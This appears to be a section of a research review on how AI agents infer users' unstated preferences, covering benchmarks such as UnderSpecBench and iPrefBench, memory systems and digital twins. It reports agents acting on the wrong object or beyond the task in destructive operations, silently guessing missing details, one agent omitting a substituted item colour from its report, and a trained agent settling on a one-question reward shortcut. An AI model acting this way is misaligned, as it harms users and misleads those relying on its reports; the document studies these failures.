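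### Guessing which one to delete

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies requests where a wrong guess can lead an agent to delete things, not just waste a reader's time. Its test, UnderSpecBench, came out in July and covers routine work on software systems, such as removing an old branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) or restarting a service. It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. For every family, the researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 in all.

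The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems, with approval steps switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run, and recorded whether the agent had acted on the wrong object or done more than the task required. Because no language model judged the actions, these results are less open to dispute than those that rely on a simulated user.

Ji and colleagues report that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and harness. Their abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the body of the paper makes clear that it isn't. The share of all scored runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 46%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code acted in about 48% and crossed one in 27%. Both crossed a boundary in about 56% of the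 runs in which they acted, so Haiku crossed boundaries in fewer runs overall mainly because it stopped more often.

How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, like "the old one", the figure was only 8.6%. A low score is natural there because the test counts just one of the candidates as right, but an agent should ask which one is meant. Vague wording about the action did less harm, presumably because an agent can often infer the action once it knows the target.

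The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have hit a shared or live system and been impossible to undo. Under the rule for acting or asking, a higher loss should make an agent ask more readily. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("Which of these three?"), whereas danger alone doesn't show that any fact is missing. In that case, it would be more useful to ask the user for confirmation ("Are you sure?").

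Whether an agent asks also depends on the software around the model, called the harness. The small OpenAI model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped at a plan or a trial run. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern: agents asked questions in an average of 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness and about 10% in the other three. The researchers who tested Codex-5.1-mini suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. If so, companies could get more questions out of their agents without waiting for better models, though it is less certain that the questions would be good.

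### Teaching a model to ask

Developers have trained models to ask for missing details since at least 2024. *Tell Me More!* (2024) introduced a collection of vague tasks, with notes on what each one lacked, and a model, Mistral-Interact. The model was trained to judge whether a request was vague, ask about the missing details and summarise what the user wanted. Its questions came with suggested answers so that users could reply faster.

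In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), telling an ordinary model to ask when it was unsure didn't work. The models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, with one reward for how to ask and another for when.

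The reward for how to ask measures what the user's reply was worth. A separate, unchanging model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once without it:

gain = log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it).

Suppose the estimate is 25% before Ana says "within walking distance" and 75% afterwards. With natural logarithms, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the agent had asked whether she was looking forward to Lisbon, the estimate would have stayed at 25% and the agent would have earned nothing. At the end of the conversation, the agent receives a positive or negative reward for when it chose to ask, based on a label that records whether the query was ambiguous.

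*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows that needless questions can hurt an agent's performance. In its experiment, a model has to work out which object a speaker means, and each question reduces its reward. A model without special training identified the right object 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for one that never asked. Its questions didn't improve its accuracy, and they lowered its average reward from 0.584 to 0.486. Agents trained with a reinforcement-learning method called ArCHer averaged 0.918. Another method in the comparison earned 0.938 by asking about every ambiguous reference and no clear one.

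Training can also teach bad shortcuts. In one run with a different method, the agent stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, and still earned a reward of 0.881. One question was usually enough to score well, so training gave the agent little incentive to learn the harder cases. A personal agent trained like this might ask about the dates of Ana's trip and then guess the budget.

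These gains may not transfer easily to personal agents. The experiment has a small set of candidates and one right answer, so the agent can simply ask questions until one candidate remains. Li and colleagues' rewards need a correct answer and a label for ambiguity, which exist for prepared questions but not for someone's weekend plans. A fixed penalty per question is also right only for users who mind interruptions that much. If activity logs are good enough, an agent could learn some preferences from them instead of asking.

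### Current models and real users

None of the tests of intent inference above included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or their successors. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did test current models, but on whether they can meet requirements that users state, rather than infer unstated ones. Its simulated users, such as a shop owner who can't install software or a student who needs an explanation of each repair, have programming tasks and personal circumstances. They reveal their requirements step by step and give feedback when the agent fails to meet them.

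GPT-6 Astra did best, completing the task and meeting all the user's requirements in 48% of the 100 cases, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5.5. These cases were also deliberately hard, because the researchers looked for tasks that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve in their original form but not with the personal requirements. Some of the failures were ordinary programming failures. The scores are no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem, but they don't measure how Astra would do on π-Bench, where it might well beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin.

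The other weakness of this research is that language models play the users. π-Bench lists this among its limitations, explaining that long trials with real people are expensive and hard to repeat. Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that model-written requests resemble real ones. They had a model remove details from researchers' finished questions, paired the results with the researchers' own first attempts, and asked GPT-4o which was which. It was right 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another, only slightly better than chance. However, this shows only that another model could hardly tell the wording apart, not that a simulated user behaves like a person once the conversation begins.

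A simulated user has a fixed list of requirements and answers every relevant question correctly. A real user like Ana may not have decided between sleep and money, or may say "anything central" because she is busy and then dislike the result. Tests therefore probably overstate the value of asking questions. The simulated users in π-Bench also keep supplying missing requirements until none is left, while a real user might give up and book the hotel herself, so completeness scores could be too high.

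Tests with simulated users may also understate agents' ability in some ways. A simulated user holds the agent to a fixed list, but a real user may accept or even prefer a plan that differs from what she had in mind. The agent also gets no credit for useful suggestions that aren't on the list, though these are much of what the companies promise.

No real user judged the reports in the study by Wen and colleagues either. The agents answered questions from existing benchmarks, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored how well they did. A more direct test would have people list what they want, make a short request as they normally would, and then judge the agent's work. They would say which of its guesses were right, which of its questions were worth answering, and which items on their list they no longer cared about.

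## Can agents learn a person's preferences from past behaviour?

An agent that knows Ana's usual budget doesn't have to ask about it. Her bookings, messages and payments contain plenty of information like this, but the program around the model has to store it and supply it for each task.

### Four ways to remember a user

The simplest method is to include the whole record in the model's input. But the record may be too long to fit, and a long record can disrupt a model even when it does fit. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a phone user's full activity log to MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating apps. The model often produced commands that the test program couldn't read, and it completed only 16.9% of the required actions.

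With *retrieval*, the program searches the record and passes on only the entries that seem relevant to the request. A common technique converts the request and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the request. A search for "a hotel for the conference" would find Ana's old hotel bills, but it might miss a message in which she complains about trams. Retrieval can also hide how often something happened. If the search returns only five of her 26 flights, the agent can't tell which seat she usually takes.

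A *summary* is a short profile that a model writes from the record in the background and revises from time to time. It takes up little space, and Ana can read it. However, the model has to select what to keep before Ana makes her next request, so it may leave out details that she will need. For example, "Likes hotels in the old town" omits that a colleague chose one of them. A mistake in the profile can also affect every later task.

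A company could also *train* a model on Ana's data. The model's internal numbers would then store some of what it knows about her, so the agent wouldn't depend entirely on its text. But it would be hard to read what the model had learned, or to correct or delete a single fact. The model would also become outdated between rounds of training, and the company would need a separate version or add-on for each user.

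OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has moved from saved notes towards summaries. The first version, from April 2024, mostly saved a note when a user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes went out of date, so ChatGPT might recommend restaurants in Singapore to someone who had already returned home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which draws memories from past chats without being asked. Since June 2026 the whole memory system has been based on dreaming. The process also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

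Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also see which stored information ChatGPT used for an answer, and edit or delete it.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, the new system makes ChatGPT better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. Most of the company's examples involve things the user has said, such as "I'm vegetarian", but it is harder to work out a preference from what someone did.

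### Jordan Avery's phone

iPrefBench tests this harder task. Ning and colleagues, from Ohio State University and Apple, used a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, all filled with data about one fictional owner, Jordan Avery. They merged the restaurant bookings, bank transfers, workouts and messages into a log of 3,051 dated events, which a language model wrote out as sentences. One entry records a $300 transfer to savings, and another a friend's message that the monthly brunch is "non-negotiable". The agent receives the full log, operates the phone by tapping and typing, and can send questions to Jordan, played by Claude Sonnet 5.

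The test has 130 tasks, each with details missing from the request. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but it has to ask Jordan for the time and party size. Ning and colleagues call the restaurant *inferable* and the other two details *ask-only*. The simulated Jordan answers the agent's questions and is told to volunteer nothing else.

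AI coding agents drafted 188 tasks, which human reviewers revised and tested before settling on the 130. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed the log until it supported a clear one. For details that an agent could learn only by asking, they tried to choose values that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent couldn't succeed by accepting those defaults. Preferences are therefore probably easier to infer in this test than from a real person's records, and guessing is less likely to work.

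A language model marks whether the agent carried out the required actions and whether it got each personal detail right. A task counts as a success only if everything is right. Two further scores measure the agent's questions:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all its requests for information

An agent that asks Jordan for the time and the restaurant's name, but not the party size, scores 50% on both measures. π-Bench would give credit for both questions, but iPrefBench counts the restaurant question as unnecessary because the answer was in the log.

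| Agent | Tasks fully right | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
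| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The agents operated the phone fairly well and got most of the inferable details right. They did much worse on the ask-only details, mainly because they seldom asked. Tasks averaged 0.89 ask-only details, but the agents sent Jordan only 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task.

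The success rates look low partly because tasks have about five criteria on average, and an agent fails a task if it misses any one of them. Some correct answers seem to have been lucky. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the ask-only details right but asked about only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged differently, so the gap is approximate, but it is too large for Kimi to have got most of its correct answers by asking.

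Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played Jordan and marked the results, which might have favoured the two Claude models. The effect was probably small, because human annotators agreed with 95.7% of its marks in a sample of 100 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave similar results when it re-marked every run. A bigger limitation is that all the results come from one invented person with unusually consistent habits.

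### How the agents went wrong

Ning and colleagues went through every failed task of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B by hand. In 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's, the agent had made at least one of four mistakes about what Jordan wanted:

- *Silent default*: the agent never noticed that a detail was open. When Jordan asked for a round trip over "a few days coming up", it booked the dates that the app had already filled in.
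- *Silent guess*: the agent noticed the gap but filled it without asking. Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", and it ordered a car for four passengers when there were five.
- *Missed inference*: the agent overlooked a preference that the log showed. Jordan always chooses a type of seat when booking a restaurant, usually the bar at a Japanese one, but the agent left the seating at "No Preference".
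- *Wrong inference*: the agent used the log but drew the wrong conclusion. Asked to record "my usual morning workout", it started a run, though Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier.

In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask Jordan, then settled on a guess. The questions that agents did ask were nearly always specific and answerable, so better wording wouldn't have helped much.

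Agents responded better to visible obstacles. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. Even so, when one agent couldn't find the cream-coloured tumbler Jordan preferred, it ordered a pink one, although Jordan would have accepted black, and didn't mention the colour in its report.

### More history or more questions?

Ning and colleagues tested companies' claim that more data leads to better understanding by giving agents no history, a selection of relevant events or the full log of 3,051 events. Qwen 3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full log brought no further gain, though this may not hold for people whose habits are less regular than Jordan's.

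More history hardly changed how many details agents got right when they could learn them only by asking. Agents asked fewer unnecessary questions, but also fewer necessary ones, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. This is probably because a long record nearly always contains something that looks like an answer. For example, Jordan's past dinners for two suggest booking a table for two tomorrow, even though there will be three people.

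Agents succeeded more often when they had to ask questions before starting. In another experiment, the agent first had to compare the request with the log, list what it couldn't determine from the log, and ask Jordan about it. Sonnet then got 82.0% of the ask-only details right, up from 41.5%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Qwen's success rate rose from 26.2% to 35.4%. However, Sonnet's precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, which means more than half of its requests for information were unnecessary.

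When Sonnet asked first, it sent 1.13 more messages per task and succeeded in 14.6 more tasks per hundred, or nearly eight extra messages for each additional success. At $0.50 a message, as in the earlier examples, asking first saves money when a failed task costs more than about $3.90.

### Messier records

Other tests suggest that agents make poorer use of unorganised records. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested agents on live websites with vague requests that they had to interpret from a user's history. According to a published summary, the success rate was only 13% at the second of three levels of ambiguity, even with the history available. The models included GPT-4.1 and o3, which are now old, so current agents would probably do better. Agents can also fail on live websites for reasons unrelated to the user.

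In *APeB* (2026), a study of shopping searches, models handled explicit searches well but struggled when the shopper had only a vague idea of what to buy. The paper attributes this mainly to poor use of the shopper's history. That seems to conflict with iPrefBench, where agents had less trouble with the log than with knowing when to ask. The records may explain the difference, since iPrefBench's reviewers made sure that the log supported a clear answer, while a shopper's history may contain abandoned searches and things bought once. In APeB, having a model use the history to rewrite the vague search before the agent started produced consistent gains.

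*PersonaTrail* (2026) tests whether web agents can infer a user's habits and recall particular past events from detailed browsing records. Both tasks remained difficult. The paper also introduces PACMEM, a memory system that stores facts about past events separately from the preferences inferred from them. PACMEM outperformed the other memory systems tested, which suggests that a summary of a user's preferences works better if the agent can still consult the events behind it.

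### When the preferences don't settle the choice

Even a complete and accurate list of someone's preferences may not determine what they would choose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether models detect such cases. In one experiment, a person ranks dishes from most to least liked, and the model has to infer whether the person prefers a meal of sushi and tiramisu or one of burgers and jambalaya.

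Suppose that the ranking is pizza, sushi, burgers, jambalaya, tiramisu. The first meal contains the better of the four dishes, sushi, but also the worst, tiramisu. To see that the ranking doesn't settle the matter, give each dish a number of points for how much the person enjoys it:

| | Sushi | Burgers | Jambalaya | Tiramisu | Sushi + tiramisu | Burgers + jambalaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
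| Person A | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Person B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

Both people have the same ranking, but A prefers the sushi meal and B the burger meal, so the correct answer is that a person's choice between these two meals can't be determined from the ranking. However, anyone with this ranking should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and jambalaya, because each dish in the first meal ranks above its counterpart in the second.

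OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified none of 60 undecidable comparisons between meals as undecidable, and the company's open model GPT-OSS-120B identified at most one. Both answered all the decidable comparisons correctly, so they could follow the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly in related tests with lists of 50 items. No model recognised more than 20% of the undecidable cases, even when the prompt allowed "can't decide" as an answer. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the single best item, usually without saying that this was an assumption. They picked it even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained about twenty slightly less preferred ones.

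Choosing the meal with the favourite dish is a reasonable guess that many people would make. But an agent that treats that guess as fact has no reason to ask the person. For example, Ana's records may show that she likes both quiet rooms and low prices, but not which matters more to her.

One remedy is to let the model answer "there is not enough information". Hosseini and colleagues tested this with another kind of question, in which the model receives 150 statements of the form "A is preferred to B" and must work out whether they connect two given items. With the extra option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from recognising none of the undecidable pairs to recognising all of them, but its accuracy on the decidable pairs fell from 100% to 33% because it chose the option too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 100% on the undecidable pairs and still answered all the decidable ones correctly.

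Letting the models write and run programs didn't help with the undecidable meals or rankings, because the models built the same assumption into their programs. Newer models have since overtaken these four and may do better, but the low recall scores in iPrefBench suggest that Claude Opus 5 and other models from the same period still often fail to identify what a record does not settle.

### Changed habits, shared accounts and gifts

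A record can also mislead because the person has changed. Ten of the tasks in iPrefBench involve a recent change of habit, like Jordan's switch from running to cycling, and the agents' scores for personal details on these tasks fell below their overall averages. Giving recent behaviour more weight can help. Suppose that Ana chose a window seat on twenty flights and then began choosing the aisle. If each flight counts 20% less than the one after it, the window still leads after three aisle seats, by 2.53 to 2.44, but after four the aisle leads by 2.95 to 2.02. A simple count would favour the window until her twentieth aisle seat. But if Ana chose the aisle on four flights only because she had a sore knee, the weighting would treat that as a lasting change. Ning and colleagues didn't test this kind of weighting. OpenAI reports a "substantial lift" from updating memories over time, but its examples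 concern dated facts, such as a trip that has ended, more than gradual changes in taste.

Shared accounts mix the habits of several people. If Ana buys oat milk and her partner buys whole milk on the same grocery account, an agent that always picks the milk bought most often will choose wrong for one of them every time. iPrefBench doesn't measure how often this happens, because Jordan's phone has only one owner. Separate profiles would help if the agent could tell who was making the request. Otherwise, it would have to ask. The best evidence for asking is the experiment in which Sonnet had to clarify a task before starting it, though its questions weren't about who was using the account.

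Gifts cause a similar problem, because the buyer isn't the person whose taste matters. If Ana buys three dinosaur books for her niece, her agent could record that Ana herself likes dinosaurs. A different delivery address or a gift message might help the agent recognise the books as a gift. If the agent still gets it wrong, a user of a system like ChatGPT's can delete the memory, but only after noticing the mistake. None of OpenAI's three measures covers how well such corrections work.

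Finally, a real preference may not apply in a new setting. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore for a user who dislikes cramped seating, so it ranks hawker centres (large halls of food stalls) last. The user may want that, or they may be willing to put up with cramped seats for a few evenings for the sake of the food. But agents do sometimes need to apply a preference from one setting in another. In iPrefBench, 35 of the tasks can only be solved by using what one app shows about Jordan to make a choice in a different app.

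When the user states an exception, the agent should follow it. For example, Jordan normally takes the cheapest car but asks for a premium one for a special occasion. On the 11 tasks of this kind, agents again scored below their average on personal details. For exceptions that the user doesn't state, PACMEM's results support storing the circumstances along with the preference. If the agent has noted that Ana stays under €150 when her university is paying, rather than just that she likes cheap hotels, it can infer that the limit doesn't apply to her honeymoon.

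## How well do models predict what a particular person will answer or do?

An agent might not need to know why Ana likes the old town if it could predict that she would book a hotel there. Researchers study such predictions mainly with *digital twins*, which are language models each given detailed data about one real person and asked to respond as that person would. Most tests use survey answers, which are easier to collect than real choices.

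### How to make and score a digital twin

To make a twin, researchers collect a person's answers to a long survey or interview and turn them into text. They give a model this text and a new question, and tell it to answer as the person would. The model is usually the same for everyone, so only the text differs from one twin to the next. The researchers then compare the twin's answer with the person's real answer, which the model was not shown. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so the aim is a twin close enough to be useful.

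Some studies count only exact matches. Others, especially those with rating scales, give partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often ask them the same questions again about two weeks later. *Test-retest accuracy* measures how closely the two sets of answers match. A twin can score higher than this, although many studies treat it as the ceiling because it seems unreasonable to expect a model to predict Ana's answers better than her own earlier answers do. Suppose Ana's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on her mood, and she says yes 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says yes will be right 80% of the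 time.

### Encouraging results from interviews and surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues made twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the first version of the study, the twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own when they retook the survey.

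Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and more kinds of personal data. The new version counts exact matches on 150 questions:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Twin given answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
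| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins reached 92% of test-retest accuracy, but always guessing the most common answer reaches 75% without using any information about the individual. The interview and survey answers closed two thirds of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency. This is a substantial gain, and almost none of it came from demographic details such as age, race and party.

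The twins may have done well partly because the interviews covered similar topics to the survey. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 survey questions. Even so, the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. This overlap is fair, because Ana's emails will also contain answers to many of her agent's questions. But it means a twin's accuracy depends on whether the record covers the topic.

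Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

An accuracy of 72.8% is modest for a personal agent. If an agent predicted Ana's choices that well and asking her cost $0.50, it should act without asking only when a mistake would cost less than about $1.84. Copying the answer she gave two weeks ago would raise that limit only to $2.44. These figures are only illustrative, because people may be more consistent about hotels than about survey questions.

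Toubia and colleagues made their twins from surveys alone. 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and reactions to classic psychology experiments. The researchers held back 88 questions, grouped into 17 tasks, and gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to the rest. With partial credit for near misses, the twins' accuracy was 71.72%, or about 88% of the test-retest accuracy of 81.72%. Random guessing scored 59.17%. Unlike Park and colleagues' interviews, the data are public, so other researchers have tested the twins further.

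### The Columbia mega-study

Well-known surveys and experiments may appear in a model's training text, so a twin could reproduce a published result without using anything about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 further studies, many with new questions. The team, mostly from Columbia University, included several creators of the original twins. They preregistered the studies, publicly recording their plans in advance.

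The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to share an article or apply for a job, and what they thought of hiring algorithms. Each participant's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. To find out how much the personal data contributed, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic details and, separately, with no personal information.

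| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 74.8% is slightly higher than the original twins' 71.72%. But the model reached 73.4% without knowing anything about the person, and adding hundreds of answers to the demographic ones raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Even random answers scored 62.9%, because the formula gives partial credit. For example, if someone's answer is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a random guess scores 71% on average.

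The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no such relationship. Personal data made a clearer difference on this measure, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation among people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence. The model without personal data scored above zero because some studies gave different people different versions of a question.

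### High accuracy without telling people apart

Suppose four people rate how much they would mind a half-hour tram ride, from 1 to 7, and two programs predict their ratings:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Program A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 92% | none |
| Program B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 67% | 1 |

Program A is more accurate, but it predicts the same rating for everyone and would do the same for a stranger. Program B's predictions are always two points too high, but they put the four people in the right order. A few real ratings would be enough to reveal this error, which can be fixed by subtracting two from each prediction. A similar correction wouldn't help program A because it has no information about how Ana differs from Dev.

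The mega-study found a similar contrast for one outcome, a rating of how little control people felt they had. Giving the twins all of a person's earlier answers, instead of demographic details alone, raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but their predictions were still nearly as far from each person's actual rating as before.

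Correlations can mislead too, depending on what they compare. Suppose Ana rates the importance of a clean room, breakfast and a shared kitchen at 7, 5 and 2, and Ben rates them at 6, 4 and 1. A program that predicts 7, 4 and 1 for both of them gets a correlation of 0.99 *across questions* for each person, because nearly everyone cares more about a clean room than a shared kitchen. But it has no correlation *across people*, because it predicts the same rating for Ana and Ben on each question.

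Peng and colleagues say this is why their correlation was so much lower than the one in the earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, who calculated theirs across questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for twins made from the Twin-2K-500 data. Depending on the model, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as in the original study. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than those of random answers.

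The personality results in the revised study by Park and colleagues probably need the same caution. Twins given only demographic details reached a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score for each trait. The correlation appears to reflect which traits people generally score high or low on, more than how individuals differ. In Twin-2K-500, for example, people averaged 4.00 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism, so a model can get much of this pattern right for almost anyone. Adding interviews and surveys did help the twins capture individual differences, and cut the average error from 0.65 to 0.47 points.

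### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins' answers differed systematically from people's. They call the most basic one *insufficient individuation*, meaning the twins were too alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the answer the model gave without personal data (a difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real person's (0.252).

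Some of this loss of variation is reasonable in a forecast. If the data show little about how Ana differs from others, the best guess is close to the average, so good predictions will usually vary less than real answers. The loss is a more serious problem when researchers use twins to simulate a population, because the simulated population will have too few people with unusual views.

The twins also showed *stereotyping*. Their answers were closest to those of the model given only demographic details, differing by 0.132 of the scale. Zhang and Ma explain that if a prompt describes someone as 65 years old, the model may also answer as if they were retired, in worse health or on a lower income, because these things often go together in its training text.

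Peng and colleagues call differences in accuracy between groups *representation bias*. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. But in the revised study by Park and colleagues, when models had both interviews and survey answers, the gaps in accuracy between education and income groups were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

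The twins' *ideological biases* favoured both people and technology. Their answers were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of their human counterparts, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok. A personal agent with the same bias might underestimate how much its user minds sharing personal data.

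The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. In the mega-study, the twins knew more than their human counterparts and chose the textbook answer more often. Toubia and colleagues had already found examples of this. When they asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of killing them, about 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did.

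People often stick with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call a default effect. In the mega-study, people showed this effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. The twins showed it for organ donation but not for green energy. Organ donation is the classic example in published research, so the model had probably learned that finding and applied it to people who didn't behave that way.

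### Forecasting a group and forecasting a person

A model can predict the average effect of an experiment without predicting how any individual will respond. If researchers shuffled the twins' answers among the people in each condition, the averages would stay the same, but the answers would be matched to the wrong people.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. They subtracted the average answer in each experimental condition from each person's and each twin's answer, then checked whether the person's remaining difference matched their twin's. The median correlation was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 experiments had correlations below 0.10.

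One experiment described the same choice in terms of either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But the correlation between individuals' answers and their own twins' answers was only 0.003. The strongest individual correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Accurate predictions about a group are therefore not evidence that a model can predict individuals, or the reverse.

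Researchers hope to use twins to recruit fewer people. Wang and colleagues calculated that, under ideal conditions, twins could reduce the number of people needed by roughly the square of the correlation, which was less than 7% even in the best experiment. In simulations of studies that had recruited only 90% of the people they needed, the twins never made up for the missing 10% at the studies' original sizes.

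Forecasts for whole groups can be much more accurate than forecasts for individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. It scored 84.3% at predicting the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys, with half credit when it predicted no difference. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 82.9% and 80.9% when given a few examples, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%.

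Opus 5.5 forecast the distribution of people's answers to new questions more accurately than the specialised system, with an error of 0.033 compared with 0.047. An error of 0.033 means that about 3 in 100 respondents would have to change their answers to make the forecast exact. Part of this accuracy comes from the similarity between groups. In another test in the same paper, using the national figure for every group gave an error of 0.056.

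Such forecasts could help a company choose a sensible starting point for new users. But even with a perfect forecast of how many conference guests prefer the nearest hotel, an agent couldn't determine whether Ana is one of them.

### Would newer models or more training help?

Newer models seem to improve forecasts of groups more than forecasts of individuals. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Making GPT-4.1's answers less random raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232, more than switching to any other model did.

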